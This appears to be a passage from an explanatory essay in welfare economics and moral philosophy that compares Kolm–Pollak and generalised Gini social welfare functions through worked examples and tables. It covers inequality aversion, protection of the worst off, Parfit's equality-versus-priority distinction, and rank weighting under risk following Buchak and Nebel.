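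For larger transfers, the rates change as the transfer proceeds. If the worst-off person in A gains a whole unit, the best-off person can lose 1.92 units under Kolm–Pollak, not 2.23, because the gap between them narrows. Under the ordinary Gini function, the best-off person can lose 4.33 units rather than 5, because their losses have a weight of 1/9 only until they fall from 9 to 5. Below 5, they rank beneath the middle person, and further losses have a weight of 3/9.

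Fleurbaey and Zambrano think that this difference between small and large transfers misleads people choosing a degree of inequality aversion. In their example, which uses an Atkinson function with ε = 2, a tiny transfer from a donor who has twice as much as the recipient can lose 75 percent and still be an improvement. This sounds extreme, but ε must already be at least 2 to approve all transfers that change both people's levels by the same percentage of their starting levels. When the donor starts with twice as much, such a transfer takes two units from the donor for each unit the recipient gains, so half is wasted, which many people would find reasonable.

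### Transfers among the poor and among the rich

In a population of four people at 1, 5, 11 and 15, the two poorest are 4 units apart, and so are the two richest. Under Kolm–Pollak with κ = 0.1, the exchange rate is therefore 1.49 within each pair. However, a small lossless transfer within the poor pair improves the sum of exponentials 2.72 times as much as the same transfer within the rich pair.

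The ordinary Gini weights for four people, from poorest to richest, are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. Because the weights fall in equal steps, a lossless transfer raises the score by the same amount between the two poorest people as between the two richest. But the exchange rate is 7/5 in the poorest pair and 3 in the richest, so a Gini evaluator tolerates more waste in the richest pair. With the single-series weights for δ = 3, which are 37/64, 19/64, 7/64 and 1/64, a lossless transfer raises the score three times as much in the poorest pair as in the richest. The evaluator still tolerates more waste in the richest pair, where the exchange rate is 7, compared with 1.95 in the poorest.

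Kolm's principle of diminishing transfers requires a transfer across a given gap in level to matter at least as much lower down the distribution as higher up. *The Principle of Strong Diminishing Transfer* (Chateauneuf, Gajdos and Wilthien, 2002) discusses it alongside a dual principle, due to Farhad Mehran and Nanak Kakwani, which compares transfers across equal numbers of positions instead. Kolm–Pollak and Atkinson functions satisfy Kolm's principle but violate the dual one. The single-series Gini functions satisfy the dual principle when δ is at least 2, and trivially at δ = 1, where the function is the mean. Apart from the mean, the ordinary Gini function (δ = 2) is therefore the least inequality-averse of them that satisfies it.

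Both principles have weak points. In A, the gaps between neighbours are equal. Moving one unit from the middle person to the worst-off gives (2, 4, 9), and moving one from the best-off to the middle gives (1, 6, 8). Kolm's principle favours the first transfer, as does the Kolm–Pollak function, whose equivalents at κ = 0.1 are 4.59 and 4.55. But the first transfer takes from the second-poorest person and leaves the two poorest with 6 units between them, while the second takes from the richest and leaves them with 7. The ordinary Gini function ranks the two results equally. The dual principle does not depend on how far apart the donor and the recipient are. Chateauneuf and colleagues regard the choice between the principles as a matter of taste.

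Combining rank weights with a curved function of levels does not let an evaluator satisfy both Kolm's principle and the dual principle. Chateauneuf and colleagues prove that the combined form satisfies Kolm's principle only if its weights are equal, and the dual principle only if its function of levels is a straight line. Only the mean satisfies both. For example, take levels of 0, 0.1, 4, 4.05 and 4.1, the ordinary Gini weights in the proportions 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, and an exponential function with κ = 0.1. Small transfers from 4 to 0 and from 4.1 to 0.1 cross the same gap. Per unit transferred, the first improves the weighted sum by 9 − 5 exp(−0.4), or 5.65, and the second by 7 exp(−0.01) − exp(−0.41), or 6.27. Contrary to Kolm's principle, the higher transfer is better, because its donor is two positions further up, although only 0.1 richer.

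They therefore propose a weaker principle, which requires the lower of two transfers to matter at least as much as the higher one when both span the same gap and the same number of positions. The Kolm–Pollak functions satisfy it, as do the single-series Ginis with δ of at least 2 and the exponential functions that use the same weights.

Gajdos (2001), in *Les fondements axiomatiques de la mesure normative des inégalités*, gives an example in which rank seems to matter even though the giver's income and the recipient's income are held fixed. One society has incomes of 2,300, 1,000, 500, 450 and 400 francs, and another has incomes of 2,000, 1,000, 600, 550 and 500. In each, someone with 1,000 francs gives one franc to someone with 500, who is in the middle of the first society but is the poorest person in the second. Any fully separable function must give the same exchange rate between 1,000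 and 500 in both societies. The ordinary Gini weights give a rate of 5/3 in the first and 3 in the second.

### Comparisons with everyone else

Both families satisfy at least the weak Pigou–Dalton principle, so neither can represent the view that an equalising transfer may do harm by widening other gaps. Chateauneuf and Moyes distinguish three versions of this view. Under the most demanding, a change is acceptable only if every gap between people narrows. The second requires that no one's *deprivation* rises, where deprivation is the sum of the gaps between a person and everyone richer. The third requires that no one's *satisfaction* rises, where satisfaction is the sum of the gaps between a person and everyone poorer. The table applies these tests to one-unit transfers, starting from (1, 3, 5, 7).

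| Transfer | Result | Every gap narrows or stays equal | Nobody's deprivation rises | Nobody's satisfaction rises | Pigou–Dalton approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest to second-richest | (1, 3, 6, 6) | no | yes | no | yes |
| Third to second from the bottom | (1, 4, 4, 7) | no | no | no | yes |
| Second-poorest to poorest | (2, 2, 5, 7) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Richest to poorest | (2, 3, 5, 6) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

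The earlier result that a separable function cannot distinguish the first view from Pigou–Dalton holds for all three views. Suppose that one person has u, another has v, and everyone else is exactly halfway between them. Moving both to the halfway point narrows every gap, so it is an improvement under all three views. For the sum of f(u_i) not to fall, the value of f at the midpoint must be at least the average of f(u) and f(v), for any u and v. A continuous f with this property is concave, so no Pigou–Dalton transfer lowers the sum.

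Rank weights can separate the deprivation and satisfaction views, but only if they rise at some point from the worst off to the best off. Consistency with the deprivation view requires each person's weight to be at least the average weight of those better off, as with 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. Consistency with the satisfaction view requires each person's weight to be at most the average weight of those worse off, as with 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Gajdos calls the separable functions extremely rigid because they cannot separate the views, and regards rank weights as a much finer instrument. However, rank weights that separate the views violate Pigou–Dalton and therefore fall outside the generalised Gini family.

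Some judgements fit neither family. Gajdos cites an example of Kolm's in which someone prefers (1, 4, 4) to (2, 3, 4) because two people in the first distribution are equal. If the third person has 3 instead of 4, the same reason favours (2, 3, 3) over (1, 4, 3). A separable function cannot reverse its ranking in this way. A generalised Gini function could in principle, but it cannot prefer (1, 4, 4) to (2, 3, 4), because an equalising transfer leads from the first to the second.

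### Sacrifice for an unlimited gain

The exchange rates above are for transfers from better-off to worse-off people, but Fleurbaey and Zambrano also examine the opposite case. Ana and Ben both have level y, and Ben can gain without limit at Ana's expense. Fleurbaey and Zambrano call the most Ana can lose before the outcome becomes worse than equality the *collateral damage*, and the level she is left with her *protected income*.

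Under Kolm–Pollak, the new outcome is as good as the old one when

exp(−κu_Ana) + exp(−κu_Ben) = 2 exp(−κy).

As Ben's level grows, his exponential shrinks to zero. Ana's exponential can therefore approach but never reach twice its original value, so her loss stays below ln 2/κ, which is 6.93 units at κ = 0.1. This is also the gap at which the exchange rate is 2.

With two gainers, the limit is ln 3/κ, or 10.99 units. With m gainers, the right-hand side is (m + 1) exp(−κy) and the limit is ln(m + 1)/κ, which grows slowly with m but has no upper bound. Gains to a million people whose levels rise without limit could justify a loss of 138 units for Ana.

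If Ana and Ben start from unequal levels, their common floor is ln 2/κ below their equally distributed equivalent. For example, if Ana has 11 and Ben 19, their equivalent is 14.22 and neither can fall below 7.29, so Ana can lose at most 3.71 and Ben at most 11.71.

Generalised Gini functions set no such limit. Suppose that everyone starts at y, Ben gains G and Ana loses L. Ana is now in the lowest position and Ben in the highest, so the score changes by w_n G − w_1 L. The outcome is as good as equality when

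L = (w_n/w_1) G.

If the best-off person's weight is positive, the largest loss for Ana that a gain for Ben can justify grows in proportion to that gain. If the weight is zero, no gain for Ben can justify any loss for Ana, but the function violates strong Pareto.

| Ben's gain | Ana's greatest loss, Kolm–Pollak (κ = 0.1) | Ana's greatest loss, ordinary Gini (three people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.2 |
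| 10 | 4.90 | 2 |
| 100 | 6.93 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 6.93 | 200 |

The ordinary Gini function protects Ana better than the Kolm–Pollak function while Ben's gain is below about 34 units, and worse above that. This threshold is higher in larger populations, since w_n/w_1 is 1/(2n − 1), but it is always finite.

Suppose that Ben gaining G and Ana losing L is exactly as good as equality. By translation invariance, we can assume that both start at 0. By scale invariance, Ben gaining 10G and Ana losing 10L is then also exactly as good as equality. So any ordering that satisfies both invariances either never allows such a sacrifice or allows sacrifices of any size. A fixed limit above zero, like the Kolm–Pollak one, requires a meaningful unit of well-being.

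### Protecting people who have little

The Kolm–Pollak limit gives no protection to a person who starts below it. Suppose Ana and Ben both have 5 and κ = 0.1. If Ben rises to 15.46, Ana can fall to 0 and the outcome is as good as before. Raising κ lowers the limit, to 0.69 units at κ = 1, but no value of κ removes the problem. The sacrifice is also a larger share of what a person has when they have less. Fleurbaey and Zambrano call the lack of protection at the bottom "a serious disadvantage" of the family.

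Their criticism is strong for incomes, where zero means destitution. It is weaker for well-being on a scale with an arbitrary zero, where losing "everything" has no meaning. An evaluator who believes there is a level to which nobody should fall for another's gain already has a reason to reject translation invariance.

Atkinson functions with ε above 1 protect a fixed fraction of a person's starting level, 2^(1/(1−ε)), which is 50 percent at ε = 2 and 71 percent at ε = 3. At ε = 1 or below, they protect none of it. Fleurbaey and Zambrano point out that applied studies often use values of 0.5 and 1, which would let a person lose their whole income so that somebody else could become a billionaire.

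Each of these patterns nearly identifies a family of separable functions. If the limit on Ana's loss against one gainer is always Δ, then f must satisfy f(y − Δ) = 2f(y), taking f to approach 0 from below at high levels. This determines how f changes over steps of Δ, but not its shape within a step. A fixed limit Ω against two gainers adds f(y − Ω) = 3f(y). Because ln 2/ln 3 is irrational, combinations of steps of Δ and Ω come arbitrarily close to any level, and only the Kolm–Pollak functions remain (above a minimum level). The same argument with fixed fractions gives the Atkinson functions.

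Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose a third class of functions, which protect a larger share of a person's income the less they have. An evaluator first chooses a baseline c below which nobody should fall. For γ above 1 and levels above c, the function is

f(y) = [ln(y/c)]^(1−γ)/(1 − γ).

As Ben's level grows, f rises towards 0, so Ana's protected level satisfies f(y_Ana) = 2f(y). Her ln(y/c) therefore cannot fall below β = 2^(1/(1−γ)) times its original value, and she keeps at least y^β c^(1−β), a weighted geometric average of her starting level and the baseline. The table shows protected levels when one person gains.

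| Starting level | Kolm–Pollak, κ = 0.1 | Atkinson, ε = 2 | New class, c = 1, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 18.07 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 93.07 | 50 | 10 |

With γ = 2, a person at 100 may be left with only 10 units. A higher γ protects everyone better. At γ = 5, a person at 100 keeps at least 48 and a person at 4 keeps at least 3.2. The new class satisfies neither translation nor scale invariance when c is fixed, so using it requires agreement on the baseline.

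Fleurbaey and Zambrano also recommend using the test to find out people's values. An evaluator who settles on a greatest acceptable loss L has chosen κ = ln 2/L. Fleurbaey and Zambrano conjecture that people will choose more inequality aversion in this test than in the usual leaky-bucket questions, where the visible loss is the waste in a transfer to a poorer person rather than the harm to Ana.

### Priority that changes with the level of welfare

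Doctors normally treat the sickest patients first, but guidelines for disasters often tell them to favour those most likely to survive. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) studies welfare functions whose inequality aversion can change in this way as overall levels rise or fall. An ordering has *increasing inequality aversion* if, whenever an unequal distribution is better than an equal one, it remains better after all levels shrink in the same proportion. With *decreasing inequality aversion*, it remains better after all levels grow in the same proportion. An ordering with both properties is scale invariant in its comparisons with equal distributions.

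Generalised Gini functions give the same ranking when all levels are multiplied by the same positive factor or shifted by the same amount, so their priority for the worse-off doesn't change in either case. Kolm–Pollak rankings are unchanged only by equal shifts, and their inequality aversion increases as all levels are scaled up. Scaling all levels by a factor is equivalent to scaling κ by that factor, so the ranking approaches that of the mean as all levels shrink proportionally towards zero. At κ = 0.5, B = (3, 4, 5) is better than A. If all levels fall to 40 percent of their original values, the ranking is the same as with κ = 0.2 at the original levels, and A is better.

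The trade-offs in Kolm–Pollak functions depend on the size of the gaps between people's welfare, not on its level. If everyone in two distributions loses the same amount, their ranking stays the same, however badly off people become.

Echenique and colleagues make the weights depend on welfare itself. A simple version can leave the planner with no consistent choice, as their ventilator example shows. One of two patients can have a ventilator, which doubles the chance of survival. Without it, the weaker patient's chance is 0.1 and the stronger patient's is 0.5 (values from a larger version of their example). Treating the stronger patient gives (0.1, 1), with a mean of 0.55. Treating the weaker one gives (0.2, 0.5), with a minimum of 0.2. Suppose that the planner uses the mean when welfare is below 0.4, which counts as a crisis, and the minimum otherwise. In a crisis the planner treats the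 stronger patient, but welfare is then 0.55, which is not a crisis. In normal times the planner treats the weaker patient, but welfare is then 0.2, which is a crisis.

Their solution is to require that the welfare level which determines the weights equal the level that those weights produce. In their main example, welfare v is the solution of

v = (1 − v) × mean + v × minimum, or v = mean/(1 + mean − minimum),

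for levels between 0 and 1. For any given v, the right-hand side is a generalised Gini score, so this is a Gini function whose weights move with welfare. Dividing all levels in A and B by 10 gives scores of 0.357 and 0.364, and B is better. If everyone then loses 0.05, the scores are 0.321 and 0.318, and A is better. No translation-invariant ordering allows this reversal.

The general class is called "Fan" functions because the curves that join equally good distributions open or close like a fan as welfare changes. Each level of welfare has its own set of possible weight lists, and welfare is the lowest weighted sum over that set. With increasing inequality aversion, the set grows as welfare rises. A Fan function is translation invariant only if the set is the same at every level, in which case it is also scale invariant.

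The larger version of the example has many patients with the same chances as before, and compares treating stronger patients first with treating weaker patients first. If there are ventilators for half of all patients, the Fan function favours treating weaker patients first when they make up less than 18.75 percent of the total. The next table adds Kolm–Pollak and ordinary Gini functions for a population in which 10 percent of patients are weaker.

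| Function | Who comes first if 5 percent of patients can have ventilators | Who comes first if 50 percent can |
|---|---|---|
| Fan function | stronger patients | weaker patients |
| Kolm–Pollak, κ = 1 | stronger patients | stronger patients |
| Kolm–Pollak, κ = 5 | weaker patients | weaker patients |
| Ordinary Gini | weaker patients | stronger patients |

The Kolm–Pollak answer does not depend on supply, because the value of treating one patient is unaffected by what happens to the others. It changes only when κ passes about 2.8. Under the ordinary Gini function, the case for treating stronger patients weakens as ventilators become scarcer, which reverses the usual logic of triage. If only 5 percent of patients can have ventilators and they all go to stronger patients, those patients rise to the top of the order, where the weights are close to zero. If half can have them, the last ventilators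 go to stronger patients near the middle of the order, whose weights are much larger.

Echenique and colleagues cite the evacuation of Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, where staff moved the patients who could walk first and the critically ill last. As examples of the opposite tendency, they cite Indonesia, which directed scholarships to its poorest pupils during the Asian financial crisis of 1997, and the American relief law of 2021, which restricted spending cuts at high-poverty schools. They acknowledge that American budget cuts after 2008 went the other way. These examples don't establish that anyone's welfare function changed, because a fixed function can recommend different policies when resources change, as the Gini row of the table shows.

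In their example of decreasing inequality aversion, two people earning $50,000 each may be better than one earning $95,000 and the other $25,000. If all four incomes double, the unequal distribution may be better, since the poorer person now has $50,000. No Kolm–Pollak function of income can represent both judgements, because doubling incomes makes equality more important under such a function. Generalised Gini functions cannot either, because doubling all incomes does not change their rankings.

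A function of well-being can produce both judgements if income is converted to well-being in a suitable way. Suppose well-being is the square root of income above $20,000, with income in thousands of dollars. The sum of well-being is then 10.95 for the equal incomes and 10.90 for the unequal ones. After incomes double, the sums are 17.89 and 18.52, so even a utilitarian would prefer the equal incomes before doubling and the unequal ones after. Whether the example is evidence of changing inequality aversion therefore depends on whether its numbers measure income or well-being.

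Decreasing inequality aversion can also make the score change abruptly. One of the Fan functions equals the minimum until everyone has more than some threshold, and the mean after that. With a threshold of 3, (3, 100, 100) scores 3, which is worse than everyone having 3.01, but (3.1, 100, 100) scores 67.7. Echenique and colleagues weaken the continuity axiom to allow such cases.

### Judgements and the families that can represent them

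In the table, "yes" means that some members of the family other than the mean, which belongs to both families, can represent the judgement. Where neither family can, the last column gives a rule that does.

| Judgement | Kolm–Pollak | Generalised Gini | Another rule that can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's priority over a better-off person grows with the gap, even if nobody changes position | yes | no | |
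| A tiny gap is enough to give the worse-off person much more weight | no | yes | |
| Priority between two people depends on how many others are worse off than they are | no | yes | |
| Of two transfers across equal gaps, the lower one always matters at least as much | yes | no | |
| Of two transfers across equal numbers of positions, the lower one always matters at least as much | no | yes, for example with δ of at least 2 | |
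| Starting from equality, one person may lose some amount for another's gain, but never more than a fixed limit | yes | no | |
| However little people have, nobody should lose all of it for one other person's gain | no | only if the best-off person's weight is 0 | Atkinson with ε above 1 |
| Equality matters less when all levels shrink in proportion | yes | no | |
| Equality matters more when all levels shrink in proportion | no | no | Fan functions with decreasing inequality aversion |
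| Equality matters less when everyone loses the same amount | no | no | Fan functions with increasing inequality aversion |
| Equality matters more when everyone loses the same amount | no | no | Atkinson |
| An equalising transfer can be bad because it widens other gaps | no | no | rank weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 |
| (1, 4, 4) is better than (2, 3, 4) because two people are equal | no | no | counting pairs of equals |

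## The philosophical dispute over separability and rank

If two policies leave a person unaffected, how well off that person is can still change how a generalised Gini function ranks the policies, but not how a Kolm–Pollak function does. Whether this is a fault in the generalised Gini depends on why worse-off people should have priority. One answer is that inequality is bad, and another is that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off, whatever other people have.

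### Equality and priority

The philosopher Derek Parfit drew this distinction in a 1991 lecture. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995) starts from an example of Thomas Nagel's. A family has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. They can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish and gain more than the disabled child would in the city. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child. Parfit suspects that Nagel would think it just as urgent if the disabled child had no sibling.

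If so, Nagel's reason is not equality. Parfit's "telic" egalitarian believes it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others, and usually also that more well-being is better. On the Priority View, benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

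The priority view leads naturally to a fully separable function. If the value of an extra unit for Ana depends only on her own level, total value is a sum of f(u_i), where f flattens as u rises, as in the Kolm–Pollak and Atkinson families. On an egalitarian view, the value of that unit also depends on what others have, and Ana's rank is a simple summary of how she compares with them.

However, people can share a ranking for different reasons, since an egalitarian can treat the gap μ − ξ as the badness of the inequality. Marc Fleurbaey's *Equality versus priority: How relevant is the distinction?* (2015) argues that someone can like both equality and separability, so some egalitarians and prioritarians may differ only in their reasons.

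Some egalitarian ideas fit Kolm–Pollak functions better than Gini ones. The philosopher Larry Temkin has suggested that the badness of inequality may not be proportional to its size. In an example from Nebel's *Utils and Shmutils* (2021), someone ranks (0, 4) and (1, 1) equally but prefers (25, 25) to (0, 100). A Kolm–Pollak function with κ of about 0.61 gives both judgements. No generalised Gini function can give both, because multiplying all levels by 25 never changes its rankings.

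Parfit's best-known argument against telic egalitarianism, the Levelling Down Objection, also concerns reasons. If everyone in A = (1, 5, 9) ended up at 1, inequality would disappear and nobody would gain. A telic egalitarian must say that this would be better in one respect. Temkin accepts such conclusions: he thinks a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are, though he would not blind anybody. Others reply that levelling down is still worse all things considered. Parfit (2012), in *Another defence of the priority view*, rejects this reply because he thinks a theory can also be implausible if it is wrong about which facts make outcomes better or worse.

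The objection cannot settle the choice between the two families, because every function in either family that satisfies strong Pareto ranks (1, 1, 1) below A.

### People whom the choice does not affect

The strongest case for separability concerns people whom no decision can affect. For two people alone, the ordinary Gini function ranks (3, 4) above (2, 6), but as shown earlier, adding a third person at 10 reverses this. If that third person died centuries ago, a historian who discovers how well they lived could overturn a decision about the living, even though the decision cannot affect the dead. Spears and Zuber (2022), in *Foundations of utilitarianism under risk and variable population*, mention the axiom that rules this out, "independence of the utilities of the dead".

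Because the ordinary Gini weights form a single series, dead people can affect the relative weights of the living only if they were better off than some of the living people being compared, as rich aristocrats might have been. Without any such aristocrats, an extra unit for the poorer of two living people counts three times as much as one for the richer. With one aristocrat richer than both, it counts 1.67 times as much, and with a hundred, 1.01 times. Evidence of a large, prosperous population in the past would therefore almost eliminate the priority of today's poor over today's rich.

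An egalitarian can accept this result. The dead have no stake in the decision, but their welfare levels help determine how badly off a living person is compared with everyone else, which matters on this view. Parfit thinks this wide scope is natural for telic egalitarians. If inequality is bad in itself, it is bad that Inca peasants and Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than people today.

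Most egalitarians would rather limit the comparison to a single society or generation. Parfit tests this with a "Divided World", whose two halves do not know of each other. Either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 140. An ordinary Gini function applied to the whole world gives the unequal case 125, so equality is better. Applied to each half separately, it gives 100 and 200, which average 150, so the unequal case is better. Limiting the scope therefore gives the poorer half no priority over the richer half. A Kolm–Pollak function does not need a boundary. At κ = 0.01, the unequal case has an equivalent of 138, so equality is again better, whether or not the two halves have ever traded with each other.

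Parfit also doubts that the limit has a good rationale. If inequality were objectionable only between people in contact, he suspects the real objection would be to its effects, such as envy or domination. If it were objectionable only within a community, the real complaint would be about social injustice, which concerns how people treat one another. Parfit calls egalitarians who make this complaint "deontic". They avoid the Levelling Down Objection, but their view does not supply a ranking of outcomes, which is what a social welfare function is for.

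The argument from the dead is weaker against people who care about relations within a living society, because they can say that a neighbour's wealth changes what it is like to be poor. But if the levels u_i already include every effect on a person's life, they include this one, and a separable function responds to it.

### Adler's choice of Atkinson over Kolm–Pollak

The legal scholar Matthew Adler has defended separable functions at greatest length. He starts from people's claims. Someone has a claim in favour of an outcome if they would be better off in it than in the alternative, so someone equally well off in both has no claim and should not affect the ranking. In *Prioritarianism*, Adler and Holtug (2019) define prioritarianism by axioms that leave the function f open, except that it must rise at a decreasing rate.

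Adler prefers the Atkinson family. He thinks that well-being has a meaningful zero but no natural unit, and concludes that doubling every well-being number must leave the ranking unchanged. Kolm–Pollak functions violate this condition. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, list specifying a ratio scale for well-being among the choices this approach requires.

In his review of Adler's *Measuring Social Welfare*, Nebel thinks that this requirement rules out the Atkinson family. Zero usually represents a neutral life, one neither worth living nor worth not living. Some lives may fall below zero, and no Atkinson function handles them acceptably. Limiting the function to societies where every life is worth living does not help, because a planner facing uncertainty would have to be sure that no policy could lead to a life below zero.

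Setting zero at the worst life in any available option would keep every number non-negative, but it makes rankings depend on irrelevant options. Suppose that Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and a planner can give each of them 1 unit or give Bob 3. The sum of square roots ranks (1, 1) above (0, 3). If a third option would make both of them 100 units worse off, zero moves down by 100 and the first two options become (101, 101) and (100, 103). The sum of square roots now ranks giving Bob 3 units higher, although the added option is worse for both people. A Kolm–Pollak function with κ = 0.5 favours helping both people in either case.

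Nebel answers Adler's objection about units by treating κ as a quantity per unit of well-being. Its numerical value changes with the unit, so only a real change in well-being can alter the ranking. Nebel compares κ to the growth rate of a tree that doubles in height every year, since that rate does not make the year the one correct unit of time. The remaining difficulty is that ethics must contain a constant, the size of gap at which priority becomes strong, and nobody has independent evidence of its value. Nebel thinks an attractive function would justify accepting such a constant, much as the law of gravitation justifies accepting the gravitational constant.

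### Buchak's argument from the veil of ignorance

Rank weights can be defended without treating inequality as bad. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, calls her view "relative prioritarianism". On this view, the relatively worse off have stronger claims, and the generalised Gini functions express how much stronger. Her *Relative Priority* adds that being worse off than others is not in itself bad for a person.

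The argument builds on the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose between societies without knowing who they will be. The economist John Harsanyi gave each chooser an equal chance of being anyone and had them maximise expected well-being, which leads to utilitarianism. Rawls denied that they could assign probabilities and had them choose by maximin. Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but replaces his rule of maximising expected well-being.

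In her theory, as in Yaari's, a person may give the better results of a gamble less weight than their probabilities. She considers someone with a dull job worth 4 who could join a start-up worth 1 with probability 0.2, 4 with 0.5, 6 with 0.29 and 7 with 0.01. The expected value is 4.01. If the person squares the probability of doing at least so well, the start-up is worth

1 + 3 × 0.8² + 2 × 0.3² + 1 × 0.01² = 3.10,

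and staying is better. Buchak's claim is that such caution is rational. Squaring, as before, gives the ordinary Gini weights.

Rational people may differ in how cautious they are, so Buchak needs a reason to give everybody behind the veil the same attitude to risk. She bases it on how we should choose for others. An acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would do nothing for a spasm and mildly relieve a pulled muscle. You might reasonably choose heat for yourself, but if you don't know his attitude to risk, you should choose ice for him. Buchak concludes that when choosing for someone whose attitude is unknown, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

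The argument then has five premises:

- People behind the veil agree on how good each life would be.
- They assign an equal chance to being each person.
- They maximise risk-weighted expected well-being, as in the start-up example.
- They have the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk.
- Their preferences determine how we ought to rank distributions.

It follows that a distribution's value is a rank-weighted sum, with weights set by that attitude. Buchak does not specify the weights, so the argument does not settle whether δ should be 2 or 3.

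The argument favours rank over distance because of its third premise. If the people behind the veil maximised the average of −exp(−κu) instead, the other four premises would lead to a Kolm–Pollak function. A reader who finds expected utility theory more convincing than Buchak's alternative can therefore use the same argument to support the Kolm–Pollak family.

Buchak also offers a justification based on complaints. A person may complain if they would have done better under another policy, and complaints from worse-off people need a stronger answer. She stresses that such complaints compare what a person has with what they could have had, not with what others have. But then someone with the same level under both policies has no complaint, and it remains unclear why their level should affect the strength of anyone else's complaint.

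Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to the second premise, arguing that equal chances require the parties to have information incompatible with the impartiality Buchak builds into the veil. Weithman concludes that rank weights may suit some distributive questions, but not Rawls's question about society as a whole.

### Averaging over people or over chances

Buchak's argument covers only distributions that are certain. When a policy's results are uncertain, an evaluator must combine levels across both people and possible outcomes, and the order can matter. The economist Peter Diamond raised the problem in 1967 in a reply to Harsanyi. As in the earlier coin-toss example, Ana and Ben both want a benefit that only one can have. Tossing for it seems fairer than giving it to Ana, though either way one of them goes without.

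The next table puts this case beside two others. A person with the benefit has 8 and a person without it has 0. The scores use a Kolm–Pollak function with κ = 0.1:

- *People first* takes the equivalent of each outcome and then averages over the coin.
- *Chances first* takes each person's expected level and then the equivalent of those levels.
- *Pooled* treats the four combinations of person and coin side as four people.

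| Policy | Heads (Ana, Ben) | Tails (Ana, Ben) | People first | Chances first | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana for certain | (8, 0) | (8, 0) | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Coin toss | (8, 0) | (0, 8) | 3.22 | 4 | 3.22 |
| Shared fate | (8, 8) | (0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 3.22 |
| Safe | (3.5, 3.5) | (3.5, 3.5) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With the ordinary Gini function, every 3.22 becomes 2 and the other numbers stay the same, so the two families face the same conflict.

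Only the chances-first method agrees with Diamond that the coin toss is better than giving the benefit to Ana. But it also ranks the coin toss above the safe policy, which has the better distribution however the coin lands. This violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that a policy is better if its outcome is better in every possible case.

The people-first and pooled methods rank the safe policy above the coin toss, although Ana and Ben each expect 4 from the toss and 3.5 from the safe policy. If people judge their own prospects by expected well-being, this violates *ex ante Pareto*, the principle that a policy is better if it gives everyone better prospects. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all maximise expected value, society must be utilitarian to avoid such conflicts with unanimous preferences.

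Prioritarians usually use pooling. It gives the same ranking as the expected sum of −exp(−κu_i), and Voorhoeve's *Matthew D. Adler* (2013) reports that Adler wants policies to maximise an expected sum of this general kind. Pooling handles shared fate awkwardly. Ana and Ben will be equal whatever happens, and each can expect more from the risky policy than from the safe one, but the planner still chooses the safe one. The planner would make the same choice for one person alone on an island.

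Otsuka and Voorhoeve (*Equality versus Priority*) argue that egalitarian views better respect both the unity of the individual and the separateness of persons than prioritarian views do. Trading a person's possible gains against their own possible losses differs from trading one person's gains against another's losses. The people-first scores reflect this difference, since they fall below the average of Ana's and Ben's expected levels only where the two end up unequal.

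Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, distinguishes egalitarianism from prioritarianism using a pair of alternatives that egalitarians must rank differently and prioritarians must rank equally. Shared fate and the coin toss are such a pair. Each person has the same chances under both, so the pooled method ranks them equally, but only shared fate guarantees equality. Broome also doubts whether prioritarianism is intelligible.

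### Nebel's objections to rank weights under risk

Buchak's theory of choice can remove the conflict in some cases. If Ana and Ben give the lower of two equally likely levels a weight of 3/4, they each value the coin toss at 2 and agree with the planner that the safe policy is better. But *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel 2020) shows that individuals and the planner can still disagree in other cases. In Nebel's examples, Cat and Dan face two equally likely states, here the sides of a coin, and both they and the planner use ordinary Gini weights for risk and inequality.

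| Policy | Heads (Cat, Dan) | Tails (Cat, Dan) | People first | Chances first | Pooled | Kolm–Pollak, κ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (32, 32) | (56, 24) | 32 | 29 | 30 | 33.1 |
| D | (32, 28) | (60, 32) | 31.5 | 31.5 | 32 | 34.9 |
| E | (24, 32) | (56, 32) | 29 | 32 | 30 | 33.1 |
| F | (52, 24) | (24, 52) | 31 | 31 | 31 | 33.5 |

The people-first method ranks C above D, although Cat and Dan would both prefer D whatever their attitude to risk. Cat gets 32 or 60 from D and 32 or 56 from C, while Dan gets 28 or 32 from D and 24 or 32 from C. The method ranks C higher because society's score under C is 32 on either side of the coin, but C makes neither Cat nor Dan safer.

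The chances-first method ranks E above D, although D is better however the coin lands. On heads, D gives the two people 28 and 32, while E gives them 24 and 32. On tails, D gives them 32 and 60, while E gives them 32 and 56. Nebel adds that a planner who could see how the coin had landed by turning over a napkin would choose D whatever they saw. Since the method ranks D below E, a planner following it would choose not to look, even though looking is free.

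Nebel argues that Buchak's veil supports the pooled method, because someone who might be Cat or Dan, on heads or on tails, faces four equally likely possibilities and has no reason to sort them into two stages. This method ranks D highest, but it also ranks F above C and E. C has a better distribution than F whether the coin lands heads or tails, by 32 to 31. E offers Cat and Dan each a prospect worth 32 to them, while F offers each one worth 31. The veil therefore leads to violations of both principles.

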